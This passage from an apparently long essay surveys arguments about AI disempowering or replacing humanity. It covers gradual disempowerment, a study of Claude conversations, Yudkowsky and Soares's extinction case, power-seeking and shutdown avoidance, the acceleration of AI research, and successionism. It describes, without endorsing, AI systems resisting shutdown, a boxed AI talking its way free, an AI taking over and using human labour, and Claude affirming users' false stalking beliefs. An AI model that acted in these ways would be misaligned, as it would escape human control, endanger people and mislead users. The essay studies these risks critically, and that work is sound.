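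States have needed people to pay taxes, work in government and serve as soldiers. Rulers know that soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991 a Soviet commando unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. Automated forces might have obeyed the order. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to predict unrest and stop it early. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may be unable to understand them without its help.

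*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that automation could weaken dictators. AI agents feel no loyalty and fear no punishment, so a ruler has little hold over them, and outsiders can hack them. Automation would also leave the ruler with more unemployed and angry citizens. These are good reasons for a dictator to worry, but they are less reassuring for citizens, because police machines that stopped obeying the dictator would not necessarily start obeying the public.

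### How each system weakens the others

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between companies, the state and public opinion can harm people just as easily as it can protect them. People usually expect the state to restrain companies and public opinion to restrain the state, but companies can also influence both. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to shape laws and attitudes to smoking. AI companies already have reason to resist regulation, and they would have more money to do so as they replaced more workers.

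Using one system to repair another can also weaken people's influence over the first. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, as both Moravec and Restrepo suggest. That restores people's spending power, but it also makes them depend on the government for money, when the government used to depend on them. If the government also protects them from manipulative AI content, it gains power over what they read. Giving voters more direct control of the government would help only if nobody had manipulated them.

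The tobacco example also supports a more hopeful reading. Doctors, courts and voters eventually acted, and smoking fell from about 42% of American adults in 1965 to under 12% today. This took decades, and it worked because the industry had not captured all the institutions that could oppose it. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI would weaken all such institutions at once, since each has its own reasons to adopt AI.

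Nobody has measured how strong these links are. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, assumed strengths for them and ran a simulation in which safeguards delayed an irreversible loss of human capacity from 15–20 years to 25–35. The result depends on those assumptions, so it is not a forecast.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several remedies, including rules that require human oversight, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that argue for people's interests at machine speed. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because competition between countries works against them, as it does against Bostrom's tax on outsourcing. They write that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process.

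### A smaller share or an empty plate

Like Bostrom, Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, a shrinking share of wealth and decisions, from absolute disempowerment, an outright loss. They compare relative disempowerment to the position of Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than ever, even though the cultures have little influence over the countries around them.

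When the loss of influence is absolute, people struggle to get what they need, because machines outbid them for land and energy or companies stop maintaining the supply chains that only people use. Entertainment might still be almost free, since machines could think cheaply, so a family could have an endless supply of films made for them and still be unable to afford the rent.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) compares this account with that of Bales, who described three ways in which AI could disempower people: by ruling them, by undermining their ability to get what they want, or simply by becoming the main influence on humanity's future. Relative disempowerment is closest to the third, and it is not obviously a disaster. Norwegians make up less than 0.1% of humanity and have little say over the world's future, but they govern their own country. A small share of a vast economy could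 be enough if people's control over their own affairs were secure. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that it would be, because the same pressures operate inside every country.

### Countries that live on oil

Some governments get their money from sources such as oil instead of taxing their people, so they need their citizens less than most governments do. Political scientists call them rentier states. Kulveit and colleagues cite them as evidence that governments listen less to citizens they do not depend on.

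Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, apply the same argument to a future government funded by taxes on AI. They also write that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which the World Bank classes as high-income. Rentier governments can be generous, and Moravec saw the Gulf states as an encouraging precedent for a population that lives on the work of machines.

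Kuwait shows why both sides can cite the Gulf states as evidence. ICWA's *Kuwait* describes a country where migrants have done nearly all the work since oil began to flow in 1946, while the state supports its citizens. For decades Kuwaitis also had the most powerful elected parliament in the Gulf. In May 2024 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Since then the state has continued to support its citizens, but it has stripped tens of thousands of people of the citizenship on which that support depends.

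Larger comparisons have had mixed results. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that oil countries might have been undemocratic anyway. They followed countries over time, in some cases from 1800, and found that they did not tend to become less democratic as oil income rose. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in 2014 that the harm appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over their oil industries from foreign companies. That timing fits the argument about AI, because until then much of the oil money did not reach the rulers.

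Some countries have stayed democratic despite large resource revenues. Norway had been a democracy for generations when it found oil in 1969, and it saves most of the revenue in a public fund. Botswana found large diamond deposits soon after independence and has held regular elections ever since. In 2024 the party that had governed it for 58 years lost an election and handed over power within days. Both countries had elections before they had the money, which is encouraging for today's democracies. But Norway is an imperfect test, because most Norwegians still work and pay high taxes.

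The Gulf states depend on human work too, though foreigners do much of it. The World Economic Forum (2019) put the ratio of local to foreign labour at 67% in Saudi Arabia and 11% in the United Arab Emirates. The position of these migrants shows a weakness in the idea of implicit control, which is that being needed protects people only if they are hard to replace or can act together. These states could not run without them, yet they have no vote and little influence, because an employer can send any one of them home and hire another.

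Oil states are only a partial test of the argument, because none has yet been able to do without human soldiers, police and officials. They do suggest that a government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes may keep them comfortable while taking away their say in government, and that strong institutions can prevent this.

### What people already hand over

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment among people who use AI today. Two of the four authors had also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two were at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The team started with 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. In a validation test, more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level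 of a human's on a four-level scale.

Researchers looked for conversations with Claude that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of these, Claude agreed with users who thought relatives or intelligence agencies were stalking them. Other users had Claude write every message to someone they were dating and asked it how long to wait before sending each one.

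The rates were much higher for personal subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with about 5% for health and less than 1% for software development. Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, and in 0.018% they had done something they regretted or that went against their values. These are probably underestimates, because somebody who regrets sending a message may never tell Claude. Even a low rate can affect many people, since 0.076% of 100 million conversations a day would be 76,000 conversations.

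Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with a moderate or severe risk rose, especially after May 2025. The researchers could not determine why. Claude may have changed, or people with more serious problems may have started leaving ratings.

Users gave the risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' fourth claim, that existing incentives can reward harm. A company that trains its models to win approval could unintentionally make them more harmful. In a separate test, however, a model that Anthropic had trained to score answers neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged disempowering ones.

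The study offers much less evidence about collective influence. By its definition, a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values is empowered, even though he cannot leave his cell. A woman who lets Claude write to her boyfriend may still vote as she would have otherwise. These rates are therefore not a reliable sign of whether people are losing control of their governments. The researchers also did not compare Claude with the friends, horoscopes and advice columns that people might otherwise have consulted.

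Private reliance would matter more if it spread to public decisions. Friends give conflicting political advice, but if half of all voters asked the same three models, a fault in one could move millions of votes in the same direction. Sharma and colleagues suggest that work could also link private reliance to public decisions. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If a speechwriter gets the job because letting a model choose the argument makes her faster, her speeches will influence voters without expressing what she thinks.

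### Whether people would let it happen

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such accounts leave out most of what people do when technology threatens them. Jedlička objects that the feedback in these accounts only ever makes things worse. People have also organised and fought back. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike, partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička notes that many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than weavers were.

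He also expects people who make their living from AI to defend it, so the conflict could be between groups of people rather than between people and machines. The European Union regulates more than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, so he thinks people are unlikely to lose influence at the same speed everywhere.

Jedlička proposes that the expectation of very powerful AI could change society before the AI exists. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's reactions to the prospect of powerful AI redirect its development. Such a shift might stop the technology or come too late, and a failed revolt could strengthen the people it targeted. He concedes that gradual disempowerment could continue for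 a long time before unrest broke out.

Kulveit and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They answer that people might not manage to notice and coordinate, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, and that automated police could contain a revolt. Jedlička knows this answer and finds it too brief. Their answer also assumes that the police are already automated, but a revolt might come before that.

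His examples suggest that when people resist matters more than how angry they are. The British government sent thousands of soldiers against the machine-breakers and made their crime punishable by death, and the factory owners kept their machines. The screenwriters won limits on AI because the studios still needed scripts. A strike works only while the employer needs the strikers, so people would have to resist early, when gradual change gives them the least reason to. Jedlička's point about differences between countries is harder to answer. Disempowerment would be global only if it reached nearly every country, and a country that kept its people in charge would not have to outgrow its neighbours as long as it could defend itself.

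### From lost influence to extinction

Kulveit and colleagues argue that disempowerment could end in extinction because it would be global and permanent, and people need a substantial part of the world's resources to live well. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) warn against treating disempowerment, permanence and extinction as a single step. People might hand over many decisions and still be able to take them back, so permanence needs its own argument. Anyone who predicts extinction also has to explain why no group would survive, given that people live in very different places and can adapt.

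The most likely explanation is that machines would crowd people out. Farming takes up more than a third of the world's land, and machines might use much of that land for solar panels or factories. This competition could starve billions of people without any machine intending it. But a million people would need only a tiny part of that land, so crowding alone does not explain why the last survivors would die.

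Industrial damage to the whole planet could harm everyone. Burning all the known reserves of fossil fuel would consume only a few per cent of the air's oxygen, so Critch's suggestion that industry might use up the oxygen is weak. Heat is a more serious threat. Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 trillion from the Sun. If industry got its energy from fuel or reactors and used 10% more each year, then after about 90 years it would release as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. At the 45% a year in Hanson's model, this would take about 24 years. People would die long before then. Machines need cooling too, so they might stop the growth or move into space, but they could probably tolerate a much hotter planet than people can.

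Critch became far more pessimistic after 2021. Kulveit and colleagues report that in 2024 he gave a 50% chance that humanity would gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result. The 50% figure is a personal judgement. He thought people would most likely cede control in the 2030s and die out in the 2040s. Crowding and heat could kill everyone that quickly only if industry grew about as fast as in Hanson's model. War could do so sooner, and Critch lists armed conflict among the possible causes.

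Humanity also wouldn't go extinct as long as someone who wanted people to survive still controlled enough machines to protect them. If most people lost their influence to a few machine owners, those owners would presumably keep themselves and their families alive. Even one billionaire with obedient machines could preserve a town if those machines could defend it against everyone else's.

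## Yudkowsky and Soares on extinction by superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley that Yudkowsky helped found in 2000. They think nobody knows how to make a superintelligence obedient, and in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) they argue that one built with anything like today's methods would kill every human being.

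### From Good's last invention to Vinge's singularity

The idea that AI could quickly overtake people goes back to I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on German codes. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

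Good thought humanity's survival depended on building such a machine soon. By 1998 he suspected that he should have written "extinction" instead of "survival", according to James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention* (2013).

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) wrote that Good had left out the most disturbing part, which is that such a machine would not be humanity's tool any more than people are the tools of rabbits. Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

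Vinge doubted that people could keep a superintelligent machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their homes by captors who thought a million times more slowly than they did. Within a few years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also set them free. He also distrusted built-in rules, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour those rivals.

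Vinge called extinction one possibility. He compared a confined machine to a prisoner, who wants to get out, but he did not explain why a machine would want anything its makers had not chosen. Yudkowsky and Soares try to explain why it would.

### Training and the goals it produces

Engineers do not write a modern AI's goals and cannot yet identify them by inspecting the trained network. They cannot infer the goals from good behaviour in training either, because many different goals could have produced it.

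Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food. Those ancestors acquired a taste for sweetness rather than a desire for energy itself, and their descendants used chemistry to make sucralose, which tastes sweet but supplies almost no energy. An AI rewarded in training for delighting its users might similarly come to prefer simulated users, who are easier to delight. Its developers would see only a helpful assistant until the AI was able to make simulated users.

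In a review of the book, the philosopher William MacAskill objected that developers have much more control than evolution had. They choose what a model learns from, test it, and retrain it when they dislike the results, much like the dog breeders in Boudry and Friederich's reply to Butler. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that these methods have to work on the first system able to overpower humanity, because if they failed, nobody would survive to try again. Tests on weaker systems may not reveal what a stronger one would do, since a system too weak to win would have good reason to behave well whatever its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot retrieve once it is in space.

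The comparison fits best if one system jumps far ahead of all earlier ones. If AI improves in many small steps, developers can learn from systems that fail without killing anyone, and can use each generation to check the next. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano gives no existing method a better than even chance of controlling a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will solve the problem during the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is circular, because people would have to trust the AI doing the research before they knew how to make AI trustworthy.

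Critics dispute this premise about training more than any other. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagree about how much can be inferred from the mostly good behavior of today's models about later systems that vastly outnumber and outthink people.

### Why almost any goal could lead to conflict

An AI whose goal had nothing to do with power could still seek it, because more energy, computers and materials would help it achieve most goals more fully, and it could achieve nothing once switched off. Suppose a machine can let people shut it down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If its favourite outcome is equally likely to be any of the ten, it will prefer to stay on in nine cases out of ten. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind for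 a large class of simplified decision problems.

But training does not pick goals at random, and developers can reward models for accepting shutdown. Some goals can also be completed, so a program built to finish one tax return gains nothing from a second power station. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that resources may become useful to a system with some other aim, but deny that every capable AI must therefore seek power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies profit from systems that pursue difficult goals persistently. They add that a complicated mind would probably want many things, and that one unlimited want would be enough to make it keep seeking resources.

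In their account, the AI kills people because it has other uses for the land, energy and matter they live on, or because they might build a rival superintelligence, not because it hates them. It would lose very little by letting Earth keep its two-billionth of the Sun's light. Yudkowsky argued in a 2024 essay that this doesn't mean it would do so. He gave the example of Bernard Arnault, one of the world's richest men, who does not give $80 to everyone who asks, although $80 is about the same fraction of his $170 billion fortune.

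But he might well give it to somebody he cared about. Christiano has argued that an AI could easily end up caring slightly about people, and that may be enough when sparing them would take so little. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the overall chance of one that killed most people at 11%, so he thought a takeover would have about an even chance of killing most people.

### Whether people would lose

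Yudkowsky and Soares expect a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence to be as one-sided as a chess game between an amateur and the best chess program. An observer cannot predict the program's moves, but can predict that it will win. People might lose to technology they had not known was possible, as the Aztecs did when they met Spanish guns.

Few critics expect people to beat a system that is far better than they are at everything and free to act. But a chess program starts with as many pieces as its opponent and could not win with only its king. An AI with no factories or soldiers would first have to get resources from people. It would also face people who had their own AI systems, unless it had pulled far ahead of those too. The argument therefore depends heavily on how suddenly the AI pulls ahead.

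The book's title also expresses more certainty than its premises support. Someone who gives each of four steps a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion a 66% chance. To reach 96%, they would have to be 99% sure of every step. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided a similar argument into six steps and in 2021 estimated about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, which he later raised to more than 10%.

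Yudkowsky calls this way of reasoning the "multiple-stage fallacy". He argues that people tend to give every step a middle-range probability and forget other routes to the same result. His warning is fair, but it does not provide the missing evidence for any particular step.

### A winner with no society

Moravec's Exes trade, fight, borrow parts of one another's constitutions and sometimes replay human history. The winner that Yudkowsky and Soares describe might be a single system, a singleton in Bostrom's sense, with nobody to trade with. It would keep humanity's physics and engineering because they work, but it would have no use for music, friendship or law unless they served its goal. If it filled the galaxy with its own equivalent of sucralose, the result would be an enormous industry but not a civilisation in any ordinary sense, and humanity would have died without a successor.

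A single winner is not certain even if the rest of the argument holds. If several companies built superintelligences within weeks of one another, the systems might have to bargain, and something like a society of machines could develop. Faster AI progress makes a single winner more likely, because a lead of a few months then means a larger gap in ability. Whether one system won or several bargained might not matter to people who had nothing to bargain with.

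### What machines would need to run without people

Either kind of winner would have to keep its own hardware working, which people do at present.

| Need | What people do now | Why machines could not take over at once |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Run, fuel and repair power stations and grids | New stations and transmission lines take years to build |
| Mining | Dig, refine and ship metals, silicon and fuel | Every site is different, so robots would have to cope with surprises |
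| Chips | Run chip factories and the thousands of firms that supply them | A single machine for printing the finest circuits has over 100,000 parts |
| Repair | Find and replace broken chips, cables and pumps | Faults vary, and the repair robots would need repairs too |

Repair would become urgent first. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, faulty processors and memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, if every fault ruined a chip, about 9% of the chips would fail in a year and about 60% in ten years. Some of the faults probably needed only a restart, but a data centre without technicians or spare parts would still decay within years.

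An AI that killed everyone today would therefore not last long itself, as Butler said of his machines. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, and in their illustrative story the AI keeps people alive while it still needs their work. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, described a similar stage in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), in which AI directs human workers until robots can replace them. A takeover could thus come years before extinction, and in between people would work under the AI's control, much as Butler imagined.

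The length of that period depends on how fast an automated industry could grow. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated the growth rate from government tables that show what each of 402 American industries bought from the others in 2017. Leontief, the economist who compared workers to horses, developed the method in the 1930s. Binder replaced human workers with robots and computers, which the economy can manufacture like other goods, and calculated how fast the whole system could expand if it reinvested everything.

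Physical output doubled about once a year, or in well under two years after Binder allowed for construction time. An economy that reinvested only half of its output would double every 20 months. These doubling times are close to the 18 months in Hanson's machine economy, although Binder used a different method and assumed no new technology.

Shortages would do little to stop this growth. Mining is only about 1% of output, so the economy could afford much more expensive ore. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown several times over, and switching to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would lengthen the economy's doubling time to nearly two years. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people.

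The start would be slower, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them. Binder expects electricity generation to double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production climbs to tens of millions within a few years.

That increase looks steep compared with the growth rate in Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, which gives an average doubling time of about three years across all types of robot. A shortage of precision gears currently limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, some 30 times present output, which is therefore about 17,000 a year. Reaching ten million would take about nine doublings, or 28 years at the average rate and nine years at one doubling a year. Binder assumes that AGI already exists and that investors are spending heavily, which would speed up growth. He also expects many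 robots to look nothing like people, so humanoid production may be the wrong measure.

Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to find something faster than copying American industry. He has pointed to algae, which are in effect solar-powered factories that can copy themselves in about a day. Binder also discusses the fastest-copying organisms and the thermodynamic limits on growth in Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*. Algae are proof that matter can copy itself quickly, but no organism makes computer chips, and nobody knows how long even a superintelligence would need to design an organism that did.

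### Signs that AI research is speeding up

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, splits the forecast of imminent superintelligence into three claims: that AI will soon do most of the work of improving AI, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any human, and that those systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. The new evidence of late 2026 mostly concerns the first claim.

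Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR, which measures the time horizons of AI models, spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the speedup, and METR tentatively guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of it.

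The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

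Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. She thought Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. In a securities filing that week, Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

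The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its dates on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI has sped up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this by November was below 4% under even the group's most aggressive model. All of the forecasters now think that an AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

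| Method | When AI could replace the research staff |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, matched to METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending recent gains in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the trend in how much of its research Anthropic automates | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The methods give similar dates, but they share much of their evidence, and a good deal of it comes from one company. When Lifland and colleagues also used a lower estimate of the speed-up for May 2026, their full model gave a later date. They published in a hurry and warn that the modelling may contain errors. The failure of their previous model is a reason both to take the acceleration seriously and to be wary of the new model.

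Christiano's warning carried unusual weight because he had been less pessimistic than Yudkowsky for years and had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that he considers it "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue goals of their own and that people could not stop them, just as one private citizen could not stop the American military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he also thinks humanity might survive under the machines' rule.

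An OpenAI board member put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He told Patel that without a slowdown there is a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within the same period. Both figures are one expert's judgements and do not come from a model that others could test.

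Erdil expects slower progress. He gives about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, whereas Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI Futures Project's update, gives more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If Kokotajlo is right and superintelligence arrives in 2027, there will be very few capable robots, and it would need people to do physical work for some time unless it found a much faster way to build.

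### Low risk today and a slower future

Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from its mid-July 2026 models to be low. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect little harm from a system too weak to take over, so a low rating cannot settle the argument with them.

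The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI is like a separate species. In *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare it to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world over decades as people and organisations learned to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power, and argue that people can decide how much power AI systems get. This challenges the inference that a machine smarter than humans would defeat them. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

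Narayanan replied to the newer evidence in September 2026, after Anthropic published a chart of how much of its research AI was doing. He argues that a company can hand many tasks to AI without automating the whole process, and can automate the process without making faster progress. He cites software as a precedent, since many teams now let AI write nearly all their code but still need people and ship new versions only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the work that falls between tasks, which nobody can specify well enough to hand over. He also worries that researchers who rely on the same few models will have similar ideas, so the field could slow down even as each researcher produces more.

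METR's November estimate counts against part of this reply, because it measured how fast the models were improving rather than how much code the staff produced. It does not refute the rest, because METR's evidence comes largely from well-defined tasks, which Narayanan expects AI to take over. A company could double its pace on those tasks while harder work held it back. Narayanan also thinks that even self-improving AI would run into limits in the outside world. Binder's figure of six years for two doublings of electricity generation may be an example of such a limit, though a takeover might not require twice as much electricity.

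Narayanan wants people to remain a bottleneck because he thinks their involvement is essential to keeping control. He thinks the main danger is a closed loop in which AI improves AI without people, and he would rather regulators focus on that loop than on limiting computing power. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause before any company closes the loop.

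## The case for welcoming machine successors, and the replies

Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop machines from replacing humanity, but successionists think the replacement would be good or right, at least if the machines were good enough. Sigal Samuel's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (Vox, 2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the idea at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised it around what he calls a "worthy successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to take humanity's place. Staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, as did people from think tanks that help shape American AI policy. When Brad Carson, a former congressman, said he wanted AI to remain a tool, Faggella called him brave and told him that most people in the room disagreed.

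One guest, a biologist, hoped that people would merge with AI and let it direct their further evolution, though he expected only a select group to make the transition. Another, a researcher from a large AI company, told Samuel it would be fine if no humans survived, because AI had learned from human writing and the human spirit would live on in it. But human writing could also outlast humanity in a library, and few people would call that survival.

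Successionists offer four main arguments: that machines would be humanity's children, that preferring one's own species is a prejudice, that better minds would create more value, and that succession is coming anyway.

### Replacing people or becoming machines

Torres (2026), in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the term "AI successionism" obscures a second group. Successionists in the narrow sense want AI systems built from scratch to displace people. Many others in Silicon Valley reject that but hope to become machines themselves, by merging with AI or uploading their minds. Torres cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has argued that people must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that uploads might someday help humanity "transcend its physical limitations", though he says they carry risks.

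Torres calls both groups pro-extinctionist. Someone could want posthumans to exist alongside ordinary people, but Torres thinks this coexistence would not last, because ordinary people would be useless to the posthumans and use up resources the posthumans wanted.

Moravec's scenario gives some support to that prediction about power, but the prediction does not show what the people Torres names want. Someone who hopes to live as software is not calling for other people's deaths, even if his plan would endanger them. Torres has a stronger case about people like the biologist at the symposium, whose plan would transform a few and leave the rest behind.

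The moral difference between the two kinds of succession is consent. A woman who uploads her mind chooses to risk her own life, whereas a company can build her replacement without asking her. Competition can blur this difference, because people have no real choice about uploading if they cannot earn a living without it.

Some arguments also support only one kind of succession. Platt reports that when a classmate at school said no machine could be truly human, Moravec imagined engineers replacing a person's neurons one at a time with parts that did the same job, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear. If it never would, a person could become a machine. But nobody's memories or character pass step by step into an AI that developers train from scratch, so the thought experiment gives no reason to regard such an AI as a continuation of anyone.

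### Machines as children

Moravec nevertheless saw robots as a continuation of humanity. He told Platt that they would not mean humanity's extinction, just as a new generation of children does not mean the extinction of its parents. The robots' first goals and methods would come from people, much as a child's DNA comes from its parents. He doubted that anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera", and he argued that robots could survive a comet or a change in the Sun that would kill everyone on Earth.

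Children take over because their parents grow old, and they don't usually force their parents out early. A couple's neighbours also don't have to give up their house when the couple has a baby. And a child inherits far more than its parents teach it. A teenager who rejects everything her parents believe still gets hungry, fears pain and falls in love, because she has the same kind of body and brain. A machine would have only what its makers and training gave it, and developers cannot yet check what that is.

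Richard Sutton, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, compares AIs to children to argue against controlling them. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asks whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who did the wrong thing. They would not, but no child grows up able to overpower everyone else, and societies have courts and prisons for adults who do harm. If an AI had the moral standing of a child, switching it off could be a grave wrong, which is a good reason not to create one until its makers have grounds to think they will never need to switch it off.

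Hanson's version of the argument rests on consistency rather than parental feeling. In essays from 2023, he argued that humanity's descendants would come to have strange values even if nobody built AI. A devout farmer of 1700 would find much of modern life appalling. Anyone who objects to AI descendants because they will not share today's values should therefore object to distant human descendants too. Hanson suspects that much of the fear of AI is ordinary hostility towards outsiders.

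This is a strong reply to anyone who wants the future to keep present values for ever, but a weaker defence of replacing humanity. Past values changed through people who raised the next generation, argued with it and resisted some of what it wanted, and the old did not have to die early to make room. Someone can accept that values will gradually change beyond recognition and still object to humanity being replaced suddenly.

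### Moravec's early critics

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, told Platt that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. In 1966 he had published ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was disturbed that people confided in it. Ten years later, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he argued that people should keep some decisions away from computers even if computers could make them. His objection to Moravec would therefore stand even if all of Moravec's forecasts came true.

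The comparison with Hitler is unfair to Moravec, who wanted nobody killed and expected people to buy their robots freely. But when Platt asked him about people who did not want this sort of progress, Moravec answered that they would "get used to it". People who buy a robot to clean the house are not deciding whether machines should inherit the Earth, and a family that bought no robots would still live with the consequences of everyone else's purchases.

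The mathematician Roger Penrose twice called Moravec's ideas "horrific" in an essay in *The New York Review of Books*. He had argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) that running a program could never produce conscious understanding. If he was right, Moravec's "mind children" would lack it. Few AI researchers accept Penrose's reasoning, which draws on a theorem about the limits of formal proof, but rejecting it does not show that machines are conscious. Moravec answered that nobody could prove a robot was not conscious if it seemed to be and said that it was. That may be a reason to treat such a robot kindly, but it is a poor reason to let robots replace the only beings known to be conscious.

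### What evolution favours

Moravec also saw succession as evolution at work. He told Platt that people like himself were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". Effective accelerationism, a movement that the physicist Guillaume Verdon helped to start in 2022, takes a similar view. Vox reports that Verdon calls it a "meta-religion" about having faith in the universe's drive towards more intelligent systems. The movement holds that people should help this process along by developing AI as fast as possible, and it has no special loyalty to biological life.

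Evolution probably has no such drive. Most living things are still microbes, and some parasites have lost organs that their ancestors had. The larger problem is that a process can have a direction without being good. Natural selection produced wasps whose young eat caterpillars alive, but that is no reason for people to help the wasps. The biologist Thomas Huxley, a famous defender of Darwin, argued in 1893 that a society makes moral progress by resisting the struggle for existence, not by imitating it.

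### Whether preferring humans is a prejudice

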